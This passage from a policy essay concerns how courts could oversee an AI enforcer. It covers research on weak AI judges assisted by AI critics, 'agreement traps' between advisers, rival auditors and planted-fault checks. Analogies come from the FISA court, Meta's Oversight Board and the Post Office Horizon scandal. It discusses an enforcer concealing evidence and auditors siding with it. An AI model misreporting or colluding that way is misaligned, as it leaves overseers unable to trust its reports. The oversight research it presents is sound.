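An AI auditor could also work as a critic, pointing out faults for a judge to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI judges less capable than the systems they assessed. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In some sessions, the same model also acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution. The judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers could check its verdict against a program's test results or the puzzle's known answer.

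Judges' scores reflected how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. The table shows how many percentage points this score changed when a critic joined the session.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 |
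| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but it remained significant. Where critics helped, they mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

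Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs that did not improve, the critic had no such advantage, and its presence made the judge less likely to check anything. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly after hearing only the proposer, it had checked the solution itself 82% of the time. With a critic present, this fell to 31%, as the judge tended to summarise what each side had said. The researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they studied only five pairs.

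Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement did about as well as those who also read the rebuttals. On the programming problems, a second adviser who argued for a solution did not help as much as a critic. A court could therefore ask an auditor for one short list of objections, each with the item of evidence that supports it, and spend the time saved checking them.

These results also complicate the case for using different developers. In each pair, the model criticised its own solutions, and in three of the five this still helped, probably because checking a program is easier than writing one. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones 76% to 91% of the time. At the gates, a copy of the enforcer might catch a clip that contradicts the summary, since anyone can compare the two, but it would have no such advantage in deciding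 what an ambiguous clip shows.

### Advisers who settle their own disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave weaker judges much harder questions, from graduate-level science and other expert subjects. They used 620 questions on which two stronger models had disagreed and one was right. In debates, each model had to defend its original answer. In the proposed alternative, the two models spent up to five rounds looking for the specific premise or step on which they disagreed, and could change their answers. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both small models.

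| Help for the judge | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Two advisers who reported separately | 57.0 |
| Two advisers who tried to settle their disagreement | 62.1 |

Since one of the two answers was always right, a judge choosing at random would have done as well as the judges did with debate. When the researchers used a stronger judge, debate did better and slightly outperformed the collaborative method. The weaker judges apparently couldn't evaluate the arguments, whereas Elasky's judges could test a solution themselves.

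The collaborative method scored highest largely because it left the judge with little to decide. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Given the method's overall accuracy, more than a third of those answers must have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues call a false consensus an "agreement trap". Following the better adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the collaborative method, though a court might not know which adviser was better.

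The experiment assumed that both advisers were trying to find the truth. It also left out questions on which they agreed from the start. Correlated errors do the most harm on those questions, because a judge who relies on disagreement to detect problems would get no warning.

If an enforcer and its auditor settled their differences before the hearing, the judges would lose their best guide to what needed checking. The judges could still use part of the method by having each system file its findings separately and then identify the exact point on which they differ. The court could keep the original findings on file even if one system later changed its answer.

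### Conditions for a real rival

Judges who use a rival AI auditor will depend on another machine instead unless the auditor can get evidence that the enforcer neither produced nor could withhold, and someone can test what it reports. An auditor from a different developer, trained on different data, helps catch errors of interpretation. For instance, one trained on real quarantines might recognise a quarantine that the enforcer had mistaken for captivity. But models from different companies can make very similar mistakes, so the court should still plant faults to see how often both systems miss the same ones.

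An auditor can find more faults if it has separate access to raw records. An auditor that has only the log cannot find an event missing from it. If the auditor receives the camera footage directly, before the enforcer's software labels or deletes anything, it can find faults in recording and some in detection. To learn of events outside the cameras' view, it would need its own sensors or a way for residents to contact it.

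The auditor, or the company behind it, also needs a reason to find faults. Paying for every alleged fault would encourage false alarms, so the court should pay only for faults that someone else has confirmed and charge for allegations that prove false. If the reward is B and the charge is C, the auditor gains on average by reporting a suspected fault when the chance that it is real exceeds C / (B + C). That threshold is 50% if the charge equals the reward and 75% if the charge is three times the reward. A court that worries more about missed faults than about wasted checks should keep the charge low.

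Somebody must then decide which alleged faults are real. If another AI system does this, the judges need a reason to trust that system too, and AI auditors may side with the enforcer. A person who can open the original clip, visit the gate or speak to the family can check the allegations without relying on either system.

Such a person does not need to check everything. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of the auditors' readings cost about $180 per factory each year, roughly a fifth of the price of the audit. If an auditor alleged 100 faults at the settlement and each took half a day to investigate, a clerk could check a random 20 in ten working days. The auditor could not predict which 20 the clerk would choose, so its developer would have a reason to make all 100 accurate.

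## Two review bodies that relied on the enforcer's account

The college staff in Gujarat could go back to a factory and measure its smoke again. Two well-documented review bodies have had to judge enforcement without being able to make a similar check themselves. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether American agencies may spy on particular people, and usually hears only from the government. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, and learns how Meta's enforcement works mostly from Meta. In both cases, other people later saw internal files and found facts that the reviewers had not received.

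### A court that hears only the government

Congress created the surveillance court in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the government had spied on people because of their political views. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from the federal trial courts, and no agency can remove them. An FBI agent who wants to put an American under electronic surveillance swears to a statement of facts, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power. A surveillance order lasts up to 90 days, and the FBI must apply again to continue.

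The procedure is ex parte, meaning the target takes no part, because warning the target would defeat the purpose. Police get ordinary search warrants the same way, but a person whose house they search finds out and can challenge the warrant if he is prosecuted. Most targets of the surveillance court's orders never learn of them.

Judge Rosemary Collyer (2019), in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, explained how the law tries to make up for the lack of an opposing party. Under the statute, the judge decides "on the basis of the facts submitted by the applicant" and may demand more information, again from the applicant. The government therefore owes the court a "heightened duty of candor". It must disclose all the material facts it has, including those that hurt its application, but no opposing party is there to notice if it doesn't.

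The weakness of that arrangement became clear in 2009. Since 2006 the court had let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, provided that analysts searched them only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of numbers, most of which had not met that condition. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in March that the government had systematically broken the condition, and for a time he required the NSA to get the court's approval for searches. More breaches followed. *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021) cites a November 2009 order in which Walton found that the NSA had sent search results to an email list of 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had received the required training.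 It also cites a 2011 opinion in which Judge John Bates found that the NSA had misled the court about a different programme.

In 2013 Walton, by then the chief judge, said in a written statement to the Washington Post that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided" and could not investigate breaches itself. It also had no ready way to check the government's claims that the breaches were honest mistakes.

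Walton added that any other court is in the same position when it enforces its orders. That is partly right, because judges rarely look for violations themselves. But if a factory ignores an order to stop polluting a river, people downstream can complain to the court, whereas an American whose phone records the NSA searched improperly had no way to know about it.

### The Carter Page applications

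Carter Page was a foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI suspected him of working with Russia, and the court approved four applications to monitor him, in October 2016 and in January, April and June 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, an internal watchdog that can read the FBI's files, published its review of those applications.

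Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*, a history of the court case that followed, reproduces the Inspector General's list of seven significant errors and omissions in the first application. Several concern reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's links with Russia. Four of the seven show how the application differed from the files:

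| What the first application told the court | What the FBI had in its possession |
|---|---|
| Page had a history of contacts with Russian intelligence officers | Another US agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and he had told it about some of those contacts |
| Steele's past reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings" | This overstated its importance, and Steele's handling agent had not approved the wording |
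| Steele reported that Page was acting as a go-between for Paul Manafort of the Trump campaign | Page had told an FBI informant that he had "literally never met" Manafort |
| Page had told an informant that Russians had offered him an "open checkbook" | He had also denied meeting two Russians whom Steele's reports said he had met secretly |

The FBI repeated all seven errors in the three renewal applications, where the Inspector General found ten more. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two applications had not shown probable cause. It did not concede this about the first two, so the errors do not prove that a fully informed judge would have rejected the first application.

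Of the four stages of evidence, selection and summary caused most of the trouble. The FBI had detected and recorded the facts that weakened its case, but then left them out of the applications or described them badly. An investigator with access to the files could therefore find the errors, while the judges, who read only the applications, could not. For example, Page's statement about Manafort was on a recording, but nothing in the application suggested that the recording existed.

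The Justice Department and the court both missed the errors because they relied on the FBI's account. Justice Department lawyers read each application before it went to court, but the FBI team had not given them the missing facts either. Their approval therefore added little to the FBI's own, like that of the second system in the gate case, which endorses whatever it finds in the enforcer's log. The court could have caught the errors at any of the three renewals, but it received much the same account each time.

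An oath can make an agent more careful about what he swears to, but it doesn't correct false information he has been given. The agent who swore to the facts in the fourth application may have been deceived in this way. Collyer's order describes an FBI lawyer whose conduct was apparently intended to mislead that agent about whether Page had been a source for the other agency.

### What the court ordered, and what a sample showed

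Collyer gave the government until 10 January 2020 to explain how it would make future applications accurate. The FBI proposed twelve corrective measures, mostly new forms, checklists and training. The court appointed David Kris, a lawyer outside the government, to assess them. Kris found them insufficient and recommended broader accuracy reviews and discipline for people who misrepresented facts. In March Judge James Boasberg accepted much of this advice. He barred FBI officials facing disciplinary proceedings from drafting applications and required the FBI to attest to the accuracy of each new application.

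These measures strengthened the duty of candour, but the judges still got their facts from the FBI. A checklist can help an honest agent remember to mention that a target has worked for another agency, but an agent who wants to hide this can still tick the box.

The Inspector General tested whether the problem went beyond Page. FBI rules known as the Woods Procedures require agents to keep a file of documents supporting every fact in an application. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OIG Lacks Confidence in FBI's Adherence to Woods Procedures*, auditors visited eight field offices and selected 29 applications concerning Americans. The FBI could not find the files for four of them, and the other 25 applications all contained errors or facts without adequate support. Boasberg wrote in April 2020 that not one of the 29 cases had a file "that did what it is supposed to do", and ordered the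 government to look for material misstatements in all of them.

DOJ OIG published the full results in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). According to its summary of the audit, the Justice Department had told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. The auditors found more than 200 other statements that the files did not adequately support, though the FBI later found support for them elsewhere. Of the more than 7,000 applications that the court authorised between January 2015 and March 2020, 183 had deficient files.

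Lawfare, a publication on national security law, read the same audit as a list of mostly technical mistakes, none of which had affected a ruling. This reading has considerable support. Less than 2% of the 209 errors were material. In the first 14 files it reviewed, the FBI found 63 immaterial errors, including misprints, and only one material misstatement or omission, which it believed did not invalidate the order. On this evidence, the Page application looks unusually bad.

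But a Woods File is a weak test for omissions, the kind of error that mattered most in the Page case. It shows whether a document supports each fact in the application, so an application can pass while leaving out a fact that would have changed the judge's mind. Five of the seven significant errors in the first Page application were wholly or partly omissions. To find omissions, an auditor would have to read the whole investigative file and look for what a defence lawyer would have used. The government also decided which of its own errors were material.

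### The outside lawyer

An amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", is an outsider who advises judges without representing either side. In 2015 Congress required the surveillance court to keep a list of at least five potential amici, each eligible to see secret material. Congress expanded the system in 2024. The rules in the U.S. Code distinguish three situations.

The court must appoint an amicus when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. Since 2024 it must also appoint one when it reviews the yearly plans for collecting foreigners' communications under Section 702, unless an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. In any other case it may appoint one, for instance to provide technical expertise.

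An ordinary application like the one about Page would probably not have required an amicus, because its difficulty was factual. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* lists questions on which amici have advised, and all of them concern the government's legal powers, such as whether it could keep phone records after a change in the law. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2022) discusses three cases where one might expect an amicus but none was appointed, including the review of Section 702 in 2016 and 2017.

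An amicus may see the application, relevant precedents and any other material that the court considers relevant, but has no right to search the FBI's files. The government may withhold privileged information, and access to secrets must be consistent with national security. The 2024 law also confined the amicus to issues that the court has identified, which makes it harder to raise a problem that the judges have not noticed. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that only the government can appeal, and that the Constitution probably would not let Congress extend this right to an amicus, who has suffered no injury.

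Another change in 2024 addresses the problem in the Page case more directly. For every application that targets an American under the ordinary procedure, the presiding judge must now designate at least one lawyer to analyze the evidence and its weaknesses in writing. The lawyer can recommend that the court refuse the application or ask the government for more information. In 2016, such a lawyer might well have asked whether Page had ever worked with another agency. That could have exposed the omission, because the FBI would have had to answer directly. But the answer would still have come from the FBI, where a lawyer apparently tried to mislead a colleague about the same question in 2017.

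The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) reports that Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of Title VII of the surveillance act. The rules on amici belong to Title I and remain in force, but there are no new yearly plans for an amicus to examine. Collection continues under an authorisation that the court reportedly gave in March 2026 and that can last a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that on 18 November it was still unsettled whether Congress would restore the programme through the yearly defence bill. If Congress does not restore it, the government will generally have to seek a separate order for each target once the authorisation ends. Those applications are also ex parte, and the lawyer's analysis is compulsory only when the target is an American.

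### Searches that nobody counted

The court's ruling of March 2026 reportedly dealt with a fault in how searches were recorded. Surveillance under Section 702 is aimed at foreigners abroad, but it also collects messages from Americans in touch with them. FBI staff who search for an American's messages need approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and must record the search and their reason. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on reports by Wired and the New York Times, analysts had used filters to narrow a larger set of results to one American's messages. The court found that this was a search like any other and ordered changes to the filters.

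Agencies had not logged these searches as searches. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, points out that the audits and the annual count could therefore miss them. Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet reported 98.9% FBI compliance on searches for Americans.

That figure could be accurate for the logged searches and still be badly misleading. In an invented example, an agency logs 1,000 searches, 989 of which comply with the rules, and its staff make another 200 unlogged searches through a filter without any of the required approvals. The official compliance rate is 98.9%, but the true rate is 989 out of 1,200, or about 82%. An auditor who checked every logged search would confirm the official figure.

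The gate judges could face the same problem. If the enforcer's software labels some night-time closures as "maintenance", a list that is complete and accurate by the software's definition of a closure will omit them. The judges would have to ask about that definition, and someone would have to tell them that it mattered. Outsiders can't easily tell how the surveillance court came to examine the filters, because the government had still not published the ruling in late October 2026, more than a month after the legal deadline.

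### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is more like a panel reviewing an AI enforcer than the surveillance court is, because Meta's software finds much of the content the company removes. Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. It also asks the Board for advice on wider policies, but describes that advice as "not binding".

When the Board reviews a single post, it has some evidence that does not depend on Meta's account. Its members can read the post, and the user can explain what it meant. Users know much less about how Meta treats other people, which was the subject of the 2021 dispute.

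Facebook, now Meta, had a system called cross-check that gave extra review to enforcement decisions against certain high-profile users. In early 2021 it asked the Oversight Board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump and to advise on how to treat political leaders' accounts. The Board upheld the suspension but rejected its indefinite length. Engadget's *Oversight Board slams Facebook’s lack of transparency in VIP moderation* quotes the Board's later complaint that the referral "did not mention the cross-check system", even though the Board believed the system covered many such leaders.

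The Wall Street Journal described the system in detail that September, using internal documents that an employee had leaked. In October the Oversight Board published its first transparency reports, which concluded that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check. The company had sometimes failed to provide relevant information and at other times had provided incomplete information. Sharma (2021) also reported, in *Facebook's Oversight Board reprimands the company over lack of transparency*, that Facebook was answering most but not all of the Board's questions.

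More appeals would not necessarily have revealed the system. Digital Watch's *Facebook's Oversight board demands more transparency* reports that by June 2021 the Board had received 524,000 cases and taken up 17, about one in 31,000. If a hidden practice affected one case in a hundred, a random selection of 17 would have only a 16% chance of including an affected case. The Board would then have to recognise the practice from the file the company supplied.

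After the leak, Facebook asked the Board to review cross-check, and the Board obtained much more information. In a December 2022 opinion, the Board concluded that the system seemed designed more to serve Meta's business than its stated commitment to human rights. It also found that Meta was not tracking whether cross-check produced more accurate decisions than its ordinary review. Meta could not have disclosed that comparison, because it had never collected the data. The Board recommended that Meta start collecting it, along with some thirty other changes.

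The Board still has no power to search Meta's systems, summon its employees or punish it for an incomplete answer. It can publish its complaints, and Meta may change course to avoid the embarrassment. In April 2025, three months after major changes to Meta's content rules took effect, the Board criticised the company for announcing them hastily and without publishing any information about prior study of their effects on human rights.

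### Violations that enforcers report themselves

In defence of both bodies, much of this evidence came from the enforcers. The Justice Department told the court about the NSA's list of numbers in 2009, and Walton restricted the programme as a result. The department also told the court about the 209 errors in the sampled applications. Facebook itself asked the Board to examine cross-check. A reviewer that depends on an enforcer is therefore not always helpless, and a duty of candour can lead the enforcer to make admissions against its own interest.

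Those admissions had different causes, however. The NSA disclosure best supports the defence because government officials made it without a public scandal, though the programme had by then been running for more than two years. The 209 errors emerged after the Inspector General had found the first ones, and Facebook's request followed the Wall Street Journal's articles. In both cases, someone with independent access had made it harder to stay silent. The FBI team that prepared the Page applications still had not corrected its omissions by the last application.

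Reports of violations are also hard to interpret without knowing what share the enforcer notices and reports. Twenty reports in a year could mean 20 violations if the enforcer reports them all, or 200 if it reports one in ten. If reports fall to ten the next year, conduct may have improved or detection may have got worse. To tell the difference, the judges need another source, such as an auditor who searches a sample of the files for unreported violations.

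Government self-reporting also depends on people with separate careers and duties. Justice Department lawyers can lose the court's trust, or their licences, if they cover for an intelligence agency. Under the 2024 law, officials who commit intentional misconduct before the surveillance court face suspension without pay or dismissal. An AI enforcer has no salary to lose, and if one system both acts and reports, no second person could refuse to sign the report. Its designers could instead have a rival auditor do the reporting.

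### What case histories can show

The Page case shows that experienced judges do not always notice when an account leaves out something important. The same omissions passed through government lawyers, a sworn statement and four rulings. The case does not show how often this happens. The Inspector General examined those applications because Page had advised a presidential candidate and the investigation had become a national controversy. An equally flawed application against an unknown person would probably have stayed in a sealed file.

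The four Page applications and the 29 in the sample make up less than half of one percent of the 7,000 or so from those years. The auditors did not choose the 29 at random, so the error rate they found may not hold for the rest. No scandals are known among the others, but that is weak evidence that they were sound, because few people outside the government had the chance to find one.

These histories also don't show how the judges would have ruled if an opposing lawyer with access to the FBI's files had argued for Page. Such a lawyer would probably have found Page's statement about Manafort, but the FBI might still have persuaded the judges with the rest of its evidence.

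The most serious gap concerns errors in detection and recording. The Inspector General could find Page's denials because an informant had recorded them. If the informant had forgotten to switch on the recorder, the files would have contained nothing to compare with the application. The FBI could not find four Woods Files, and it did not know whether three of them had ever existed.

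## Machine evidence in criminal courts and the duty to disclose

The FBI's files contained the facts that the surveillance court needed, but judges have a harder problem when the records themselves are wrong. In the 2000s and early 2010s, British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran or worked in local post offices, largely on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of these people itself, so it controlled the evidence much as an AI enforcer would. Unlike the surveillance court's targets, the defendants could answer the case against them in court. But they had no access to the records of Horizon's faults, and the law in England and Wales required judges to presume that the computer was working.

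### How a shortfall arose

Post Office branches began using Horizon, software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in 2000. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) explains that Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches and often owned the shops around them, compared these figures with what was actually there. They had to declare the accounts complete at the end of each trading period before they could start the next one.

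Horizon gave him no way to dispute its figures. He could phone a helpline, but the Post Office treated even a shortfall he had challenged there as an undisputed debt. He had to cover it from his own money or future pay. Some borrowed to do this. Others could not pay and hid the shortfall by falsifying their accounts, which was itself a crime.

Anyone could count the money in the safe independently, but the total it was compared with came from the Horizon software. If Horizon recorded a customer's £2,000 deposit twice, an honest branch would appear to be £2,000 short, and an auditor who counted the cash correctly would confirm the apparent shortfall.

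Sources count the resulting cases differently. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. The Law Gazette gives more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. The second figure is larger, probably because it includes cases that other prosecutors brought. Neither figure is a count of innocent people, since some cases may have rested on other evidence.

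### The presumption that the computer works

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. The Law Gazette reports that in 1995 the head of the Post Office's criminal law division complained about the rule in a letter to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The lawyer called it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", proposed a presumption that the machine was in working order, and mentioned that the Post Office might need its computerised accounts to prosecute subpostmasters. In 1997 the Commission recommended repeal, which took effect in 2000, the year the Post Office's Horizon accounting system reached its branches.

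Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must then prove that it was working. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not.

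The practical case for this rule is that most computer records are accurate, and courts would struggle if prosecutors had to prove how every device works in every driving case. But software that is nearly always right can still be wrong in a large share of the cases that reach court. Suppose that in one year Horizon creates a false shortfall in 50 of 10,000 branches, and staff steal from another 50. The accounts are correct in 99.5% of branches, yet half of the 100 shortfalls are false. Prosecutors look only at branches with shortfalls, where the presumption is much less reliable than it is across all branches. The same applies to an AI enforcer that watches thousands of peaceful settlements and seizes the gates of the few that set off its alarm.

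### What the defendants could not see

A defendant needed evidence of a fault in Horizon before the court would make the Post Office prove that there wasn't one, and Fujitsu had the best evidence. When a subpostmaster's complaint to the helpline reached Fujitsu's investigators, they opened a record known as a PEAK. Information from these records went into a Known Error Log, which described faults more generally. Fujitsu also kept audit data showing every keystroke at every branch. The Post Office had a contractual right to Fujitsu's information about Horizon, but the Court of Appeal, which heard appeals from 42 people, knew of no PEAK or Known Error Log that the Post Office had disclosed to any of them.

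Subpostmasters could not easily have identified the faults themselves. Each saw only his own branch, so a bug that affected 40 branches looked like an unexplained local loss in each one. Fujitsu could also insert or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without telling the subpostmaster, and an inserted transaction would look as if he had entered it.

Seema Misra, whom the Post Office successfully prosecuted in 2010, asked for Horizon data before her trial. Staff objected because the contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests they could make each year. The following January, the officer responsible for disclosure listed an article about Horizon's reliability as "sensitive" because the defence could use it to blame the system. Misra's own side had supplied the article, so she lost nothing, but the officer treated its usefulness to the defence as a reason to withhold it, when it was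 a reason to disclose it.

Keeping section 69 might not have protected these defendants. A Fujitsu employee supplied statements for several prosecutions and ended most of the statements by saying that he fully believed Horizon would record data accurately. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that this employee had known of at least two bugs and had not mentioned them in his statements. Under section 69, a court might have accepted a statement like his as proof that the computer was working. A requirement to prove reliability helps only if the proof comes from someone who has looked for faults and has no reason to hide them.

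### How the fault records came out

Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* dates the first public account of the problem to 2009, when the magazine told the stories of seven subpostmasters. In 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior accounting manager at the Post Office, wrote an internal report defending the Horizon software. He cited successful prosecutions as support for the view that subpostmasters were guilty and the software was sound. But the courts had relied on Horizon's figures to convict, so the convictions were not evidence that the figures were right.

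Ismay also considered an independent review and warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court. He wrote that any sign it doubted its own systems would mean halting all its prosecutions. The duty to disclose gave the Post Office a reason not to look for faults. It did not commission a review until 2012.

Another document from 2010 discussed a bug then affecting about 40 branches and set out three ways of dealing with it. Fujitsu could change the branches' figures directly, which might lead to questions about tampering. The Post Office could recover or refund the money through its normal processes, but that might show branches that Horizon could lose data. Or it could write off the loss, although some branches might be owed money. The document also noted that news of the bug might affect legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures. The Post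 Office should have disclosed the bug in those cases.

In 2013 Clarke advised the Post Office to collect all reports of Horizon faults in one place, so that prosecutors would know what to disclose. The Post Office began holding a weekly conference call. Clarke soon heard that someone had ordered minutes from one call destroyed, and that the Post Office had received this advice: "If it's not minuted it's not in the public domain and therefore not disclosable." He replied that this was wrong in law. The episode illustrates why, as the formal models suggest, a duty to keep records matters as much as a duty to disclose them.

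The fault records finally came out because more than 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office in the High Court, in the *Bates* litigation. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the case. In a letter in autumn 2019, after the main hearings, the Post Office (2019) admitted that it might still not have disclosed earlier versions of the Known Error Log.

In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in the High Court case *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*. He identified 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts and found that 22 of them had caused lasting errors. He also found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the version that replaced it in 2010 was only slightly better for much of its life. The Court of Appeal later relied on his findings.

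Fraser had witness testimony as well as Fujitsu's records. According to one of those records, Royal Mail engineers had visited a branch and seen "phantom" transactions themselves, though Fujitsu still blamed the operator. A subpostmaster who had trained others to use Horizon testified that £2,000 vanished when he moved it between two terminals. Fraser also criticised the Post Office for using management data to question witnesses, because the data was confusing and sometimes wrong. The keystroke records would have been far better evidence, but the Post Office had avoided them because obtaining them from Fujitsu took time and money.

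In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It dismissed the other three appeals, in which the Post Office had argued that the prosecution did not depend on Horizon. In the 39 successful cases, Horizon's data was the only evidence of any shortfall, as the court recalled in its *Approved Judgement between Roger Allen and Others and Post Office Limited*. Further appeals followed, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute.

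The appeals also showed how much a determined opponent can miss. The Post Office's new lawyers reviewed millions of documents and disclosed Clarke's advice in November 2020. Fraser had never seen it, despite years of litigation and two long trials.

### What prosecutors must hand over

The law already required the disclosure that Horizon defendants needed. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors in England and Wales must give the accused any undisclosed material that might reasonably be considered capable of weakening the prosecution's case or helping the defence. The duty continues after conviction. An official code also requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry and to record and keep information that may be relevant.

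The American duty comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady, sentenced to death for murder, admitted taking part but said that his companion had done the killing. Prosecutors had withheld a statement in which the companion admitted the killing. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold evidence that the accused has requested, that is favourable to the accused and that is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Later rulings extended the duty to cases without a request and to favourable evidence known only to the police. They define evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

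Under the English test, prosecutors must disclose material that might help the defence. The American test is harder to apply before trial because prosecutors must predict how much difference a document would make to a case they have not yet heard. A prosecutor who is sure the defendant is guilty will probably predict that the document would make very little difference.

In both systems, the prosecution initially decides what is relevant. A defendant who suspects something is missing can ask a judge to order its disclosure, but usually has to explain what it is and why it would help. A subpostmaster who had never heard of the Known Error Log could not identify it in such a request.

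#### What happens after a breach

A court that learns of a failure to disclose before trial can order disclosure or give the defence more time. In exceptional cases, it can halt, or "stay", the prosecution. English courts do this if a fair trial is impossible, or if trying the defendant would offend the court's sense of justice. An appeal court can quash a conviction, and one did so on both of these grounds in the 39 Horizon cases. In the United States, the usual remedy is a new trial, though Brady won only a new hearing on his sentence.

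These remedies protect defendants better than they deter prosecutors. Suppose an enforcer's operator has a document that would lose it the case, and there is a probability *d* that the judges will discover it if the operator hides it. Winning is worth *V* to the operator, and *S* is any penalty beyond losing the case. On average, hiding the document gains the operator

(1 − d)V − dS

compared with disclosing it. If the only penalty is losing the case, then *S* is zero and the operator always gains by hiding the document. To remove that incentive, *S* must be at least V(1 − d)/d. That is equal to the value of winning if judges discover half of all concealment, but nine times that value if they discover a tenth of it.

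The Horizon case suggests that the chance of being found out can stay low for years. The 42 appellants were convicted between 2003 and 2013, but most of the records that undermined their convictions came out only in the late 2010s. Penalties for individuals have been even slower. In June 2026, Computer Weekly reported that the solicitors' regulator had referred a former Post Office general counsel to a disciplinary tribunal for allegedly failing to give oral evidence to the public inquiry. The regulator and the police were still investigating the scandal itself.

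### Making the user of the software prove that it works

Reform of the presumption has moved slowly too. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) set out proposals that the Ministry of Justice had requested. The ministry held a public call for evidence between January and April 2025. BCS, the professional body for computing, told the ministry that the presumption was increasingly unfit for purpose, according to Computer Weekly. In September 2026 the ministry still stated on its page that a summary of the responses would appear "in due course", and the government had apparently not changed the presumption.

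The Ministry of Justice suggests confining any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. The presumption would remain for evidence that a device merely captures, such as video or a breath-test reading. In the gate case, the reform would cover the enforcer's finding that guards held residents captive, but not the footage of the gate. But a lawyer quoted in the Law Gazette points out that even simple devices may contain a layer of software. If the camera's clock is wrong, the footage may show the family accurately but give the wrong date.

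National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports that the government acknowledged that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court about its software. The change might still put defendants in a better position to question the evidence.

American rule-makers have considered a similar requirement for AI. Under existing federal rules, an expert witness's evidence must be based on reliable methods, but a party might avoid this test by presenting a machine's output without an expert. Under proposed Rule 707, a party offering AI output that would normally come from an expert would have to show that it was based on sufficient data and reliable methods.

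The rule's prospects looked poor in the autumn of 2026. The responsible committee had received more than 70 written comments, and in May it decided not to recommend the rule for the time being. A revised draft in the report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) would require the party offering AI evidence to give its opponent reasonable notice and, ordinarily, to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years. At a meeting in October, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), expert panellists struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* then described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

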